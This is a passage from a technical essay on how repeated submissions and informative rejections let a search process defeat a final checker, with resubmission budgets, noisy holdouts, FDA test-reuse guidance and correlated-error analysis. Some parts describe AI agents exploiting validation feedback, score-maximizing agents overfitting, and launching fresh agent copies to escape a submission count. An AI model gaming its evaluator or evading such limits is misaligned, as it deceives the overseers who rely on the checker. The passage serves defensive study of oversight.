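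An honest engineer can follow the same recipe by adjusting a plan one setting at a time and keeping every adjustment that raises the checker's score. Dwork and colleagues simulated an ordinary-looking version, with 10,000 random attributes and labels unrelated to them. Their analyst kept the attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign in the training and holdout sets and was large enough in both, then combined 500 of them by sign. The resulting classifier appeared to be over 63% accurate on both sets, although no classifier could do better than 50% on new data.

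Similar attacks work on real benchmarks. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) submitted thousands of systems that sent each question to one of two language models at random, then combined the systems by majority vote. They compared two kinds of leaderboard on four benchmarks. One revealed a submission's overall score only if it set a new record. The other revealed a submission's task-by-task results unless an earlier submission had beaten it on every task. The final system ranked first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones in 49% of trials with the first leaderboard and 95% with the second. The attack was deliberate and used 2,048 submissions on one benchmark and 32,768 on the others. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development has a similar effect.

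### Counting the possible messages

The list argument extends to rejections that say more than "fail". Let R be the number of different messages that a rejection can carry. Before the first submission there is one possible transcript, before the second there are R, before the third R², and before submission i there are R^(i−1). The searcher may have a different plan ready for each, so the list becomes a branching tree. The number of different plans in it is at most

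1 + R + R² + … + R^(s−1) = (R^s − 1)/(R − 1),

or simply s when R = 1. By the union bound, the chance of accepting a bad plan is at most δ times that number. Only one branch of the tree gets used, but the checker's own answers select the branch, so the bound has to cover all of them. Dwork and colleagues prove the underlying rule for data analysis in general: if each fixed output leads to a bad event with a chance of at most β, then choosing among N outputs after seeing the data leads to one with a chance of at most Nβ.

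The flooded river example shows that this bound can be exact. Suppose each rejection from the newer map also indicates whether the nearest open bridge is upstream or downstream, so R = 2. The searcher tries bridge 32 first, then bridge 16 or 48, and halves the remaining stretch each time. Six submissions are always enough, because 2⁶ − 1 = 63. The one-word hint therefore raises the chance of a false acceptance from 9.5% to 100%.

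| Content of each rejection | R | Plans the bound must cover over five submissions |
|---|---|---|
| "Fail" only | 1 | 5 |
| A direction, such as upstream or downstream | 2 | 31 |
| One of four error categories | 4 | 341 |
| A margin on a ten-point scale | 10 | 11,111 |
| The failing step of a 100-step plan | 100 | 101,010,101 |

Error categories reveal the least of the details commonly added to a rejection, but combining them with other details multiplies the number of possible messages. For example, four categories and a margin reported on a ten-point scale make 40 combinations.

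A **counterexample** weakens the guarantee far more. It describes a simulated case in which the plan fails, such as a particular combination of weather, load and broken parts. If it lists 20 conditions, each present or absent, it has more than a million (2²⁰) possible forms. A checker with a δ of one in a million then offers no guarantee from the second submission on. The searcher may still fail to exploit the counterexample, but the bound can no longer rule out that it succeeds.

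More precise **margins** give the searcher more information. Blum and Hardt (2015) point out in *The Ladder* that organisers of machine-learning competitions had long rounded scores and limited resubmissions without much theory behind either habit. Their leaderboard publishes a new score only when an entry clearly beats the previous best. *VERSE* (2026), which describes a system that improves the software around AI agents, calculates how much information several kinds of feedback can reveal about a validation set of m tasks. Feedback on whether the latest version improved has 2 possible values, a count of failed tasks has m + 1, and a list of which tasks changed outcome has up to 3ᵐ. For 100 tasks, these reveal up to 1, 6.7 and 158 bits respectively.

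The searcher can learn from response times even when every answer reads "fail". A checker that works through a plan and stops at the first failure answers sooner when the failure comes early. If the searcher can tell 100 different delays apart, R is 100. The operator can prevent this by releasing all answers at a fixed hour. Crashes and time-outs also count as messages unless the operator reports them as plain failures.

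The people around the checker can leak information too. If they see the full result and allow another attempt only when the plan came close, the permission reveals that the margin was small. A note that the plan lacks a signature or exceeds a published page limit reveals nothing about the checker, because it depends on the plan alone and any checker would have sent it. R counts only the differences that depend on the checker, and it has to include every message that could have been sent, however short the actual one was.

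A yes-or-no answer gives the searcher this little information only because the first "yes" ends the process. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026) analyses a search that continues after each success and learns in every round whether the new candidate beat the old one. Either answer is then possible in every round, so k rounds can produce 2ᵏ different sequences of answers. For scores averaged over N test cases, the safety margin has to grow roughly in proportion to √(k/N). Gallego also proves that some searches can inflate their scores at that rate if their programs can recognise individual test cases and behave differently on them.

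Working systems seem to exploit feedback far less than such bounds allow. *VideoHarness-SRSI* (2026) measured how far scores on reused validation questions exceeded scores on held-out ones when an AI system repeatedly rewrote its own video-analysis software. The average gap was 2.0 points when the system could not see the text of the questions, and 2.9 and 3.2 points with two richer kinds of feedback that included the text. The larger gaps with richer feedback fit the theory, but the gap grew far less than the number of possible messages did. Bounds on R protect against the most effective possible use of the feedback. That standard is right for a plan that could do lasting harm, but probably too strict for routine software tuning.

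### Noisy answers

Another approach is to give more informative answers but add noise to them. Dwork and colleagues call this the *Reusable Holdout*, and their main algorithm for it is Thresholdout. For each quantity the analyst asks about, Thresholdout compares the training set average with the holdout average, adding random noise to the comparison. If the two are close, it returns the training average, which the analyst could already compute, so the answer reveals only that the two are close. If they are far apart, it returns the holdout average, also with noise added, and deducts one unit from a fixed budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out.

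The noise ensures that no single sample in the holdout set has much influence on any answer, a property called *differential privacy*. This keeps the analyst from tailoring a result to those particular samples. In their overview *Guilt Free Data Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues report that Thresholdout can answer exponentially many questions in the size n of the holdout set, as long as at most roughly n² answers expose a mismatch.

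That condition is hard to meet in a search for plans. The search favours plans that the search model scores too highly, so the two models' scores will often differ on the plans it submits, and each such difference uses up budget. Nakkiran and Błasiok make the same criticism for science, where unrestricted exploration may produce mostly bad hypotheses. If a rejection reports only that the plan failed, the number of rejections can be exponential in n, because the error rate of a typical statistical test shrinks exponentially as the holdout set grows, while the risk grows only in proportion to s. The Generic Holdout also works with any kind of test, whereas Thresholdout needs averages over many independent samples, which a single simulator or learned model may not provide.

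But the Reusable Holdout gives the analyst the approximate correct value, which a bare "fail" does not. Someone who wants to learn from the data, instead of just getting one result approved, may need that value.

### Measuring leaks as information

Counting messages treats them all as equally useful to the searcher. Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, measure instead how strongly the final choice depends on chance. Let φᵢ be the measured score of option i, let μᵢ be its true value, and let T be the option that the analyst ends up choosing. Then

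|E[φ_T − μ_T]| ≤ σ · √(2 · I(T; φ)).

The left side is the bias, the average amount by which the chosen option's score misstates its true value. On the right, σ is the typical size of the noise in a score, and I(T; φ) is the *mutual information* between the choice and the scores, which measures how much can be learned about one from the other. Noise in the scores can therefore cause bias only to the extent that it influenced the choice. If the analyst chose before seeing any score, the mutual information and the bias are both zero.

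The sign-combining analyst learned 10,000 signs, each worth ln 2 (about 0.69) in the formula's units. With score noise of about 0.1, the formula limits the average bias to about 11.8. The actual bias was about 8, so the bound is reasonably close.

Mutual information is an average, however, so limiting it is the wrong guarantee against a rare disaster. It can be low even for a channel that occasionally reveals the whole checker, if the channel usually reveals nothing. Under a formula from Dwork and colleagues, if a bad event has a one-in-a-million chance without any leak, one bit of mutual information could allow that chance to rise to about 2.5%. A message that can take only two values also carries at most one bit, but the counting bound limits the chance to two in a million. *Calibrating Noise to Variance in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2017) also describes the lack of high-probability guarantees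 as a drawback of mutual information. For a check before an irreversible step, it is safer to limit the number of possible messages than to estimate how informative they are on average.

### What silence costs an honest designer

A designer who receives only "fail" can't tell what to repair. If 20% of submissions are good, a plan rejected by the checker from the earlier Bayes example has only about a 1.3% chance of being good, so the designer should believe the verdict. But the fault could be a single weak joint or the whole concept, so the designer may throw away a nearly sound plan or use the next submission to change the wrong part.

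In some settings, limiting feedback to a yes or no hurts performance little, if at all. Bertran and colleagues gave their research agents either full validation scores or only word of whether each model had improved on the best so far. Across eight datasets, the agents with the one-bit answers did as well as the others or slightly better on held-out data. Sun and colleagues ran a classification task for 200 rounds, returning only the decision to accept a change or keep the current system. None of the accepted changes were false improvements, compared with up to 20.7% under other methods, and the final performance was within 0.04 percentage points of the best alternative.

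Both experiments gave the searcher plenty of reliable data. A research agent with a large training set can find out for itself why a model does badly, because that data comes from the same source as the validation set. A designer whose plan has exploited the search model is worse off, because that model still predicts success. Withholding the reason for a rejection probably does much more harm in that case, though neither experiment measured it.

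The designer can get a diagnosis from a source other than the final checker. Dwork and colleagues suggest keeping a separate dataset just for corrections, and Nakkiran and Błasiok suggest another holdout set for anyone who wants to report exact p-values. For plans, this means adding a second held-out model and showing the designer the full details of its rejections. That model then becomes part of the search, but the final checker's guarantee still holds if the checker is independent of the diagnostic model and still returns only pass or fail.

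## How many resubmissions the checker survives

Once the people in charge have chosen ε, the highest total chance of accepting a bad plan that they will tolerate, the counting bound tells them how many submissions they can allow. This number is the *resubmission budget*. If every rejection reads only "fail", the bound is sδ and the budget is ε/δ. If a rejection can carry any of R messages, the budget is the largest s for which

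(R^s − 1)/(R − 1) ≤ ε/δ.

With ε at 1%, the budgets are:

| Content of each rejection | R | Submissions at δ = 10⁻⁴ | Submissions at δ = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Fail" only | 1 | 100 | 10,000 |
| One of two messages | 2 | 6 | 13 |
| One of four messages | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| One of sixteen messages | 16 | 2 | 4 |
| A ten-bit score, roughly a percentage with one decimal place | 1,024 | 1 | 2 |

These are worst-case guarantees. With two possible messages and a δ of 10⁻⁴, a seventh submission raises the bound on the chance of a false acceptance above 1%, but it doesn't make a false acceptance likely. The chance reaches the bound only if the searcher has a different bad plan ready for every possible transcript and each plan depends on a different error in the checker. Few real searches come close to meeting those conditions, though the search among the 63 bridges did.

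A better checker helps much more when rejections are bare. Reducing δ from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁶ multiplies the budget by 100 in the first row, but adds only seven submissions in the second and one in the last. No realistic improvement to the checker can make up for reporting scores.

The formula assumes that every rejection has the same R, but an operator can vary it. A detailed message multiplies the number of plans that might follow it but not the number before it, so it reduces the submission budget less the later it comes. Suppose δ is 10⁻⁶ and the operator reveals the failing step of a 100-step plan once, with all other rejections bare. If that happens after the first submission, the budget falls from 10,000 to 100. If it happens after the 5,000th, 50 more submissions remain. After the last permitted submission, the operator can release the complete results without affecting the budget, provided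 that the checker never judges another plan. The operator must settle the timing in advance, because choosing which failure to explain in response to the results would itself reveal information.

### Keeping the checker after a plan has passed

A courier firm that has found one sound route will soon want to check another, probably against the same map. So far, the process has ended at the first pass. If the checker stays in use, the searcher can continue after a pass as well as after a rejection, and the timing of the pass gives it new information to use.

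Let k be the number of acceptances after which the checker retires. Before each submission, the transcript is a string of passes and failures with fewer than k passes in it. Counting every such string over s submissions gives

C(s, 1) + C(s, 2) + … + C(s, k)

possible plans, where C(s, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from s. The chance of accepting any bad plan is at most δ times this sum. Nakkiran and Błasiok round the sum up to sᵏ, which is easier to remember but can be several times too high. For a checker with a δ of 10⁻⁶, the exact sum gives these figures:

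| Acceptances allowed | Possible plans in 100 submissions | Bound on accepting a bad plan | Submissions allowed at ε = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.01% | 10,000 |
| 2 | 5,050 | 0.5% | 140 |
| 3 | 166,750 | About 17% | 39 |
| 4 | 4,087,975 | No guarantee | 22 |
| No limit | About 10³⁰ | No guarantee | 13 |

Allowing a second acceptance reduces the budget the most, from 10,000 submissions to 140. With no limit on acceptances, the budget is 13, the same as with two-message rejections, because every submission then has two possible answers that the searcher can act on.

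Carrying out an accepted plan also shows the searcher how well it works. That doesn't enlarge the count, because a plan's outcome doesn't depend on the checker's answers. But if an accepted plan fails, the searcher has found one of the checker's errors and can submit variations that exploit it. The guarantee covers the chance of the first such failure and doesn't apply to submissions after it.

### One checker or a fresh one each time

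Replacing the checker after every submission would make this counting unnecessary. If each new checker is independent of the earlier ones, everything the searcher has learned concerns checkers no longer in use, so a bad plan again passes with a chance of at most δ. Over s submissions, the chance of accepting a bad plan is then at most 1 − (1 − δ)^s. For 100 submissions at a δ of 10⁻⁴, this bound is 0.995%, compared with 1% for a single checker with bare rejections, which is too small an improvement to justify building 100 checkers.

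Fresh checkers can even be worse than a fixed one. A deterministic fixed checker that rejects a plan once will reject it every time, while each fresh checker gives the plan another chance. If a searcher submits one bad plan 100 times, the plan has at most a 0.01% chance of passing the fixed checker but might have nearly a 1% chance of passing one of the fresh ones. Fresh checkers probably also give small variations on a rejected plan a better chance of passing.

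The comparison changes when the searcher sees scores. At a δ of 10⁻⁶, a ten-bit score leaves a fixed checker with a budget of 2 submissions, while fresh checkers can still handle about 10,000. Fresh checkers also remove the penalty for earlier acceptances. With three acceptances in 100 submissions, the bound is 0.01% with fresh checkers and about 17% with a fixed one.

Fresh checkers are expensive, though. Dwork and colleagues point out that drawing new data for every adaptive question makes the total grow in proportion to the number of questions. For some checkers, a larger test set is a cheaper way to get the same protection. Suppose a checker runs each plan on n independent test cases and passes it only if its success rate beats the lowest acceptable rate by 10 percentage points. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average can stray by chance, a plan whose true rate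 is no better than that minimum passes with a chance of at most e^(−0.02n). To keep the total risk of 100 submissions at 1%:

| What the searcher learns | Cases in one reused set | Cases in 100 fresh sets |
|---|---|---|
| Bare rejections, one acceptance | 461 | About 46,000 |
| Bare rejections, three acceptances | 832 | About 46,000 |
| A ten-bit score each time | About 34,500 | About 46,000 |

Keeping the test set through three acceptances therefore takes less than twice as many cases, while reporting scores takes about 75 times as many and gives up about three quarters of what reuse would save. But this works only if the cases are independent samples of the situations the plan will face. A simulator can't reduce its δ by running more cases, because the same wrong equation affects all of them.

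A new random subset of an old test set is also no substitute for a fresh test set. Nakkiran and Błasiok note that their sign-combining analyst still succeeds when each hypothesis is tested on a different random subset of the same data. *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant* (2026) reports a similar attack, in which a program made 8,000 queries to a panel of 200 test items and saw only the scores. The paper measured how far the score on the reused panel exceeded the score on fresh data, and a gap of up to 1.64 could be due to the panel's limited size. With exact scores from the full panel, the gap was 3.24 and the attack succeeded in all 20 runs. With a new subsample for each query, the gap was 1.37, just under the limit. Withholding information worked better against this attack, as the gap was zero both when scores were rounded and when they were shown only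 after a clear improvement.

### How medical regulators ration test data

Medical testing has long had to deal with the reuse of test data. Computer-assisted detection devices are programs that mark possible tumours, polyps and other abnormalities on medical scans. Manufacturers test these programs on scans whose correct diagnosis is known. Such scans are slow and costly to collect, so a manufacturer that has improved its program will be tempted to test it on the same scans again.

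The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) discourages reusing test data. Under its 2022 guidance, *Clinical Performance Assessment*, manufacturers should test a program on newly acquired cases if it has had any training since its last test. If only something like the style of the on-screen marks has changed, they may be able to reuse the old scans, as long as the clinicians who read them are new and don't know the earlier results.

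A manufacturer that still wants to reuse scans should draw them at random from a larger database that keeps growing, retire scans made with outdated equipment, and limit each case to a small, fixed number of uses. A "firewall" should keep the scans away from everyone outside the assessment team, especially the program's developers, who may learn only summary results. The manufacturer should also record who used the data each time, the test conditions and the outcome. A companion FDA document on testing the programs without a clinician recommends nearly the same controls.

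None of this is binding, and neither document specifies how small the limit on reuse should be. The rules are loose by the standard of the worst-case table, because a summary result reveals far more than "fail" does and might leave room for only one or two tests. The protection comes mostly from replacing the data. If the database grows and the use of each case is capped, what a developer learned from the last test applies to only part of the next one. The amount of protection depends on how much the two tests overlap, which the FDA doesn't limit directly.

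The FDA asks the manufacturer to report results separately for scans it has used before and scans it has never used. If the program does clearly better on the old scans, its developers have probably tuned it to them, intentionally or not. The agency admits that results from these smaller groups are less precise. The records should also show how often the manufacturer used the same scans to test other programs or designs, including tests it never reported to the agency. Without that history, a manufacturer could test twenty designs and submit the one that scored best as if it had been the only one.

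*Recommendations for the creation of benchmark datasets for reproducible artificial intelligence* similarly calls for either limiting the number of test runs or using a different part of the dataset for each run.

Gossmann, Sahiner and Pezeshk (2018), in *Test data reuse for evaluation of adaptive machine learning algorithms*, simulated developers who repeatedly updated a program and tested it on the same data. The programs overfitted to the test data even when the developers saw only one overall score per test. Thresholdout, Dwork and colleagues' method of adding noise to the answers, greatly reduced this overfitting and made the reported scores only slightly less certain.

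In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022), Feng, Pennello and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco and the FDA object that such methods, including a 2021 sequel to Gossmann's work, need very large test sets or a lot of noise. Their alternative tells the developer only whether each update is approved. The process continues after an approval, so T updates form a tree of 2ᵀ − 1 possible models, or 32,767 for 15 updates. Dividing a 10% error limit equally among them allows each test a false approval rate of about three in a million, a standard few real improvements could meet on a small test set.

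Feng and colleagues first simulated a developer working without any correction. The developer started from the best possible model, so every change made it worse, and tried 50 changes on a test set of 100 cases. After each approval, the developer pushed further in the same direction. With each test run at the 10% level, at least one harmful change won approval in 75% of the runs. By the end, the model's AUC (the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one) appeared from the tests to have risen by at least 0.02, but it had fallen by 0.025 on average. Yes-or-no answers therefore give no protection if nobody keeps a budget. All the corrected methods held the error rate to 10%.

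In a second simulation, an honest developer retrained a model as new data arrived, with up to 15 tests on 800 cases. Dividing the error limit equally among the tests led to 2 approved updates on average, while three newer methods led to 4.5, 5 and 5.5. The best of these reached an average AUC of 0.80, compared with 0.75 under equal division. A strict error limit can therefore block real improvements, and how many it blocks depends heavily on how the limit is divided.

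Most of the gain came from *recycling*, which means that when an update is approved, its share of the error limit goes to later tests. This is sound because the limit is on the chance of approving even one bad update. If the approved update was good, its test could not have caused an error, and if it was bad, the guarantee had already failed. The other two methods also account for similarity between updates, since near-copies tend to pass or fail together. One of them requires the developer to describe in advance how the updates will be made.

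In a special case of recycling, a firm whose plans nearly always pass could give the whole error limit, δ, to the first test, carry it over to the next test after each approval, and retire the checker at the first rejection. The list of plans the searcher would submit if every plan passed is then fixed in advance. The checker can accept a bad plan only if it accepts the first one on that list, so the total risk is at most δ, however many plans it examines. But a checker that wrongly rejects 10% of good plans would last for only about ten submissions.

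### Why reused test sets have held up so well

Machine-learning researchers have broken these rules for years with surprisingly little harm. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) examined more than a hundred competitions on the platform Kaggle. Competitors could test their entries repeatedly against one held-out set, which determined a public ranking. A second set, used only once, decided the final result. If competitors had adapted to the public set, their scores should have dropped on the final one. The study found little evidence of a substantial drop.

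Researchers also built new test sets for the image collections CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Accuracy fell by 3–15% on the new CIFAR-10 set and 11–14% on the new ImageNet set. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) attributes most of the drop to differences between the old and new images rather than to years of reusing the old test sets. It also notes that no earlier study had isolated the effect of tuning every model in a comparison on the test set.

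Ordinary competitors probably learn less about the test set than the worst case allows. Blum and Hardt suggested that researchers mostly respond to convincing improvements on the previous best. If they ignore small differences in score, those differences can't influence their later entries. Entries to a competition also resemble each other, so a thousand of them may behave like far fewer independent attempts. And most competitors want a method that works and have plenty of training data to find one with, whereas the attacks in the literature add up hundreds of meaningless fluctuations in score.

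Bertran and colleagues tested another explanation, that successful methods are simple enough to describe in a few words. A short description has little room for the quirks of a particular test set. One AI agent developed a model using validation scores, and another then tried to rebuild it from a short prompt, without seeing the scores or the code. Prompts of 32 tokens (words or parts of words) were largely enough to match the original's performance. For one language model, 16 tokens were enough, but 8 were not.

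This failed in the same experiment when the agents had direct access to the validation data and instructions to maximize their score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out result. These false gains disappeared when a new agent rebuilt the models from short prompts. The comparison flagged every exploiting checkpoint and wrongly flagged 9% of the honest ones. A similar check might work for plans, though a good plan for a bridge or a power grid may not fit into a prompt as short as 32 tokens.

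The Kaggle record is also less reassuring when feedback is more detailed. Allouah and Duchi study leaderboards that track the best score under many different weightings of their criteria. They prove that with a fixed number of criteria, the required test set size grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions, k. Once the number of criteria reaches roughly log k, the size grows much faster, with √k. The Kaggle evidence comes mainly from rankings with a single score, so it doesn't settle what would happen with separate results for cost, speed and safety.

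The reassuring results from Kaggle apply only partly to plans. A competition can tolerate a small error in everyone's score, but a single false acceptance of a plan may be the disaster that the checker was meant to prevent. Bertran and colleagues work through a case with 50 queries and 7 improvements on 5,000 validation cases, with only yes-or-no answers. By the seventh improvement there are about 14 million possible transcripts, yet the margin of error only doubles, from 2.4 to 4.7 percentage points. For a checker with a fixed δ, the same count would multiply the risk by 14 million. The record of reused test sets is therefore reassuring about an extra submission when the plan is harmless, but it doesn't justify allowing one when the plan can't be undone.

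### A stopping rule

Before the first submission, the operator has to settle the budget by writing down ε, the value assumed for δ and the grounds for it, the pass mark, every message a rejection can carry, and the limits on submissions and acceptances. An operator who can adjust the checker's strictness need not divide the error limit equally. A rule that allows 0.5% for the first submission, 0.25% for the second, and half the previous amount for each later one never exceeds 1% in total, so it needs no fixed number of submissions. Statisticians who run clinical trials call this *alpha-spending*. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) divides an error limit among an AI agent's proposed updates to itself in a similar way, but freezes each update before drawing a fresh sample to test it.

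Someone other than the searcher should keep the count, ideally whoever operates the checker. Every plan the checker examines counts against the budget, including withdrawn plans, unreported tests, and runs that crashed after checking began. Each checker should have a single count across all projects and companies. Otherwise a searcher could get a new budget by renaming the plan, founding a subsidiary, or launching a new copy of an AI agent with the old one's notes.

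Whether teams share results matters as much as how many attempts they make, so an operator who can't prevent sharing has to count them as one searcher. Suppose ten teams each get 10 submissions and one acceptance from a checker with a δ of 10⁻⁶. If the teams learn nothing of each other's results, the total risk is at most 0.01%. If they share results, they are in effect one searcher with up to ten acceptances, and the bound guarantees nothing.

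A long run of rejections should trigger a review before the budget runs out, because the budget limits how often the process goes wrong but doesn't measure how trustworthy a late pass is. In the earlier example, the search method is equally likely to be decent or hopeless. Suppose the checker passes 95% of good plans and has a δ of 10⁻⁴. A first pass after 20 rejections is still 97% likely to be a good plan. After 50 rejections, that probability falls to about 5%, even though half the budget of 100 is unused, so repairing the search model is then more useful than trying another plan.

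Once the submission limit is reached, the checker is retired and can't be used to approve any more plans, however close the last one seemed to passing. Raising the limit then would defeat the purpose of setting it, especially if the people who decide have seen the results. The checker is also retired if its contents leak or an accepted plan turns out to be bad. The operator can then give the retired checker to the searcher in full, to explain the old rejections and improve the search model. New submissions have to wait for another checker that the searcher has learned nothing about, and if nobody can build one, the plan stays unapproved.

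## When the checker shares the search model's errors

The δ used to set a resubmission budget is based on the assumption that the searcher has no information about the checker, but a searcher can have a good deal of information about a checker it has never queried. If the search model and the checker make the same mistakes, a plan that exploits an optimistic error in the search model will probably pass the checker too.

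Suppose the search model and the checker each pass a fraction p of all bad plans. Let ρ be the correlation between their verdicts on bad plans, which is 0 if the verdicts are unrelated and 1 if they always match. The share of bad plans that pass both models is

p² + ρ · p(1 − p).

But the checker only receives plans that already score well on the search model, so what matters is how many of *those* bad plans it passes. Dividing by p gives

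p + ρ(1 − p).

| Correlation ρ | Bad plans that pass both models (p = 1%) | Bad plans that fooled the search model and also pass the checker (p = 1%) | The same share at p = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 0.01 | 0.02% | 2% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 11% | 10% |
| 0.3 | 0.31% | 31% | 30% |
| 1 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

At ρ = 0.3 and p = 1%, the checker passes about 31% of the bad plans that fooled the search model, so even one submission exceeds a 1% limit on total risk. A pass is also much weaker evidence that a plan is good. If 20% of submissions are good and the checker passes 95% of good plans, a plan that passes is 96% likely to be good at ρ = 0 but only 44% likely at ρ = 0.3.

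The last column shows that making both models a hundred times stricter hardly helps unless they also become less alike. With bare rejections and a δ of 10⁻⁴, a correlation of just 0.01 reduces the budget from 100 submissions to none.

The formula also describes a checker that copies the search model's verdict on a fraction ρ of bad plans and judges the rest independently. If the copying comes from one flaw that every available model has, adding a third or fourth checker doesn't help.

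A low correlation between the two models' errors can still be dangerous if one model is much stricter than the other. Suppose the search model passes 1% of bad plans and the checker passes 0.01%, but the search model also passes every bad plan that the checker passes. The correlation is then only about 0.1, yet the checker passes 1% of the bad plans that get through the search model, a hundred times its overall rate. Measuring the checker's pass rate on those plans directly is therefore safer than relying on a correlation.

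### Where shared errors come from

The courier firm's two maps could be wrong in the same place for several reasons. They may share **data**, so a surveyor's mistake about one bridge appears on both. A map from a separate survey would fix that. They may also share an **architecture**, the method that turns data into predictions. Two programs that trace roads from aerial photographs may both label a shadow as a bridge, even if they were trained on different photographs.

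**Physical assumptions** are harder to fix with more data because they weren't learned from data. Two bridge simulators that treat the riverbed as rigid will both miss a collapse caused by the riverbed giving way, however many bridges their makers measure. **Developers** who work on both models bring the same misunderstandings to each and tend to test them on the same cases.

An **omitted variable** is something that neither model represents. If neither map records weight limits, a route that sends a heavy van over a weak bridge will look acceptable on both, and comparing the maps won't reveal the problem.

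### Disagreement that was there before the search

An experiment in drug chemistry varied the training data separately from other causes of shared errors. Chemists use search programs to invent molecules that a model predicts will act on a chosen protein. In *On failure modes in molecule generation and optimization*, Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues (2019) trained three random forests, classifiers that count the votes of many decision trees, to predict this activity. The first was trained on half of the data and guided the search. The second was trained on the same half with a different random seed, so it differed from the first only by chance. The third was trained on the other half. The search never used the second and third, which served as controls.

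As the search progressed, the first classifier's score kept rising, while both control scores fell behind and sometimes declined. Renz and colleagues concluded that the search was exploiting quirks of the first classifier and its data. They suggested stopping a search when the control scores stop rising. That might give better molecules, but it makes the controls part of the search, so a final check would need another model.

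Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022) repeated the experiment in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*, first measuring how much the classifiers disagreed without any search. They held out a tenth of the molecules, trained the classifiers on the rest, and compared the scores on the held-out molecules and their close chemical relatives. Among the molecules that the first classifier scored highest, its scores already differed from the third classifier's by about 0.3 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. For one target protein, EGFR, the top molecules scored 0.5 to 0.6 with the first classifier and below 0.2 with the third.

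Langevin and colleagues then estimated the range of control scores to expect if the search had only moved toward ordinary molecules that scored higher on the first classifier, without exploiting its errors. The actual control scores did not fall below that range. The classifiers probably disagreed because the data were poor. The three datasets had only 667 to 842 molecules each, and one had just 40 active ones, so equally accurate classifiers could prefer quite different molecules.

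The gap nearly disappeared when the classifiers agreed from the start. Langevin and colleagues achieved this agreement once by dividing a new dataset into closely matched halves, and once by changing the settings of the random forests so that they relied less on single examples. But they also started these searches from molecules like those in the training data, which could explain part of the improvement. They acknowledge that the search may still have exploited the classifiers in the original experiment, so their result shows only that exploitation isn't needed to explain the gap.

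The cause of a disagreement affects what to do next, though not whether the checker should reject the molecule. If two models differ by 0.3 on ordinary high-scoring plans, a difference of 0.3 on an optimized plan is no evidence that the search exploited its model. Shortening the search is then unlikely to help, but better data might. An operator should measure this baseline disagreement first and treat only a larger gap as a sign of exploitation.

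In the two tasks where the classifiers agreed, one search method still produced molecules unlike any practical drug, with repeated rings and long chains containing sulphur–sulphur bonds. All three classifiers predicted only activity against the target, so their scores didn't account for whether a molecule was practical as a drug.

### What protein filters miss

Both molecule studies compared predictions with other predictions. Protein design has large collections of designs with laboratory results, which show how often a filter is wrong. A *binder* is a protein that attaches to a chosen target, for example to block a virus. Designers usually filter candidate binders with structure predictors, models such as AlphaFold that predict a protein's shape and give a confidence score for each prediction.

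*ProtDBench* (Liu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested several predictors on designs for nine targets. Laboratory tests had identified 1,385 of these designs as binders and 478,391 as non-binders. For each target, the study took a sample that included only some of the non-binders and kept the 1% of candidates to which each predictor gave its highest confidence scores. The predictors found largely different binders. Combining their selections found many more binders for several targets. Keeping only the designs that the predictors agreed on lost binders quickly as more predictors were added.

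That is evidence about false rejections, but the safety of a final check depends on false acceptances. Two predictors could reject different good designs and still accept the same bad ones, so this evidence doesn't show that their false acceptances are independent.

Liu and colleagues also tested two filters on a smaller set of designs from RFdiffusion, an AI system that generates proteins. This set had 139 binders and 432 non-binders. Its makers had already selected the designs with AF2-IG, a version of AlphaFold2, before sending them to the laboratory. Liu and colleagues applied an AF2-IG filter again and compared it with one based on another predictor, Protenix-Mini. Their figures imply these rates:

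| Filter | Binders that pass | Non-binders that pass | Likelihood ratio of a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| AF2-IG, already used in the selection | 75% | 72% | 1.05 |
| Protenix-Mini, not used in the selection | 42% | 15% | 2.9 |

Passing AF2-IG a second time is almost no evidence that a design will bind, because selection had already used most of AF2-IG's predictive information. Passing Protenix-Mini is still informative, although part of its advantage may be that it is a better predictor. However, Protenix-Mini rejects more than half of the binders, and requiring designs to pass both filters would keep at most 58 of the 139 binders. A 15% false acceptance rate is also far too high for a plan that could do lasting harm.

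*Improving de novo protein binder design with deep learning* describes the same effect in about a million earlier designs. Designers had already used a physics-based energy score as a strict filter, and that score barely separated binders from non-binders. A learned model that predicts structural accuracy still partly separated them.

The design program BindCraft uses structure predictors from one family for both the search and the filter. According to *Ovo, an open-source ecosystem for de novo protein design*, which describes software that includes BindCraft, the search repeatedly adjusts a protein to improve its score from AlphaFold2 multimer, a version for complexes of several proteins. Another program then redesigns the parts of the protein away from the binding site, and AlphaFold2 monomer tests the result. The paper calls this test an "orthogonal check" because the monomer version was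 trained only on single proteins. This removes one shared source of error, but a mistake built into AlphaFold2's design could affect both versions and let a bad protein through.

Liu and colleagues warn that a filter from the same family as the search model can make designs of this kind look better than they are, even if the two use different versions of the model. *Fast and Ultra-Capable Protein Design*, which presents a rival design system called Genie 3, mentions a similar hypothesis that programs like BindCraft may outperform others partly because the filter rewards the same thing as the search.

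However, BindCraft's designs also work in the laboratory. In *One-shot design of functional protein binders with BindCraft*, Pacesa, Nickel and colleagues report success rates of 10% to 100%, depending on the target. In *Behind the Paper*, BindCraft's developers recall that 7 of the first 9 designs they tested bound to their target. They had turned to AlphaFold2 because it was already good at picking out promising designs, and they wondered why they shouldn't design with it directly. This supports the reply to MacDermott that a good enough signal may be worth more in the search than in the check. But the evidence for the high success rate comes from laboratory tests, and the monomer filter could not have provided it.

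### Programs written separately

If shared developers are a problem, different people could build the two models. Software engineers have tried this since the 1970s, calling it N-version programming. Several teams write a program from the same specification, and the system uses the answer that most of the programs give. The method assumes that separately written programs fail independently.

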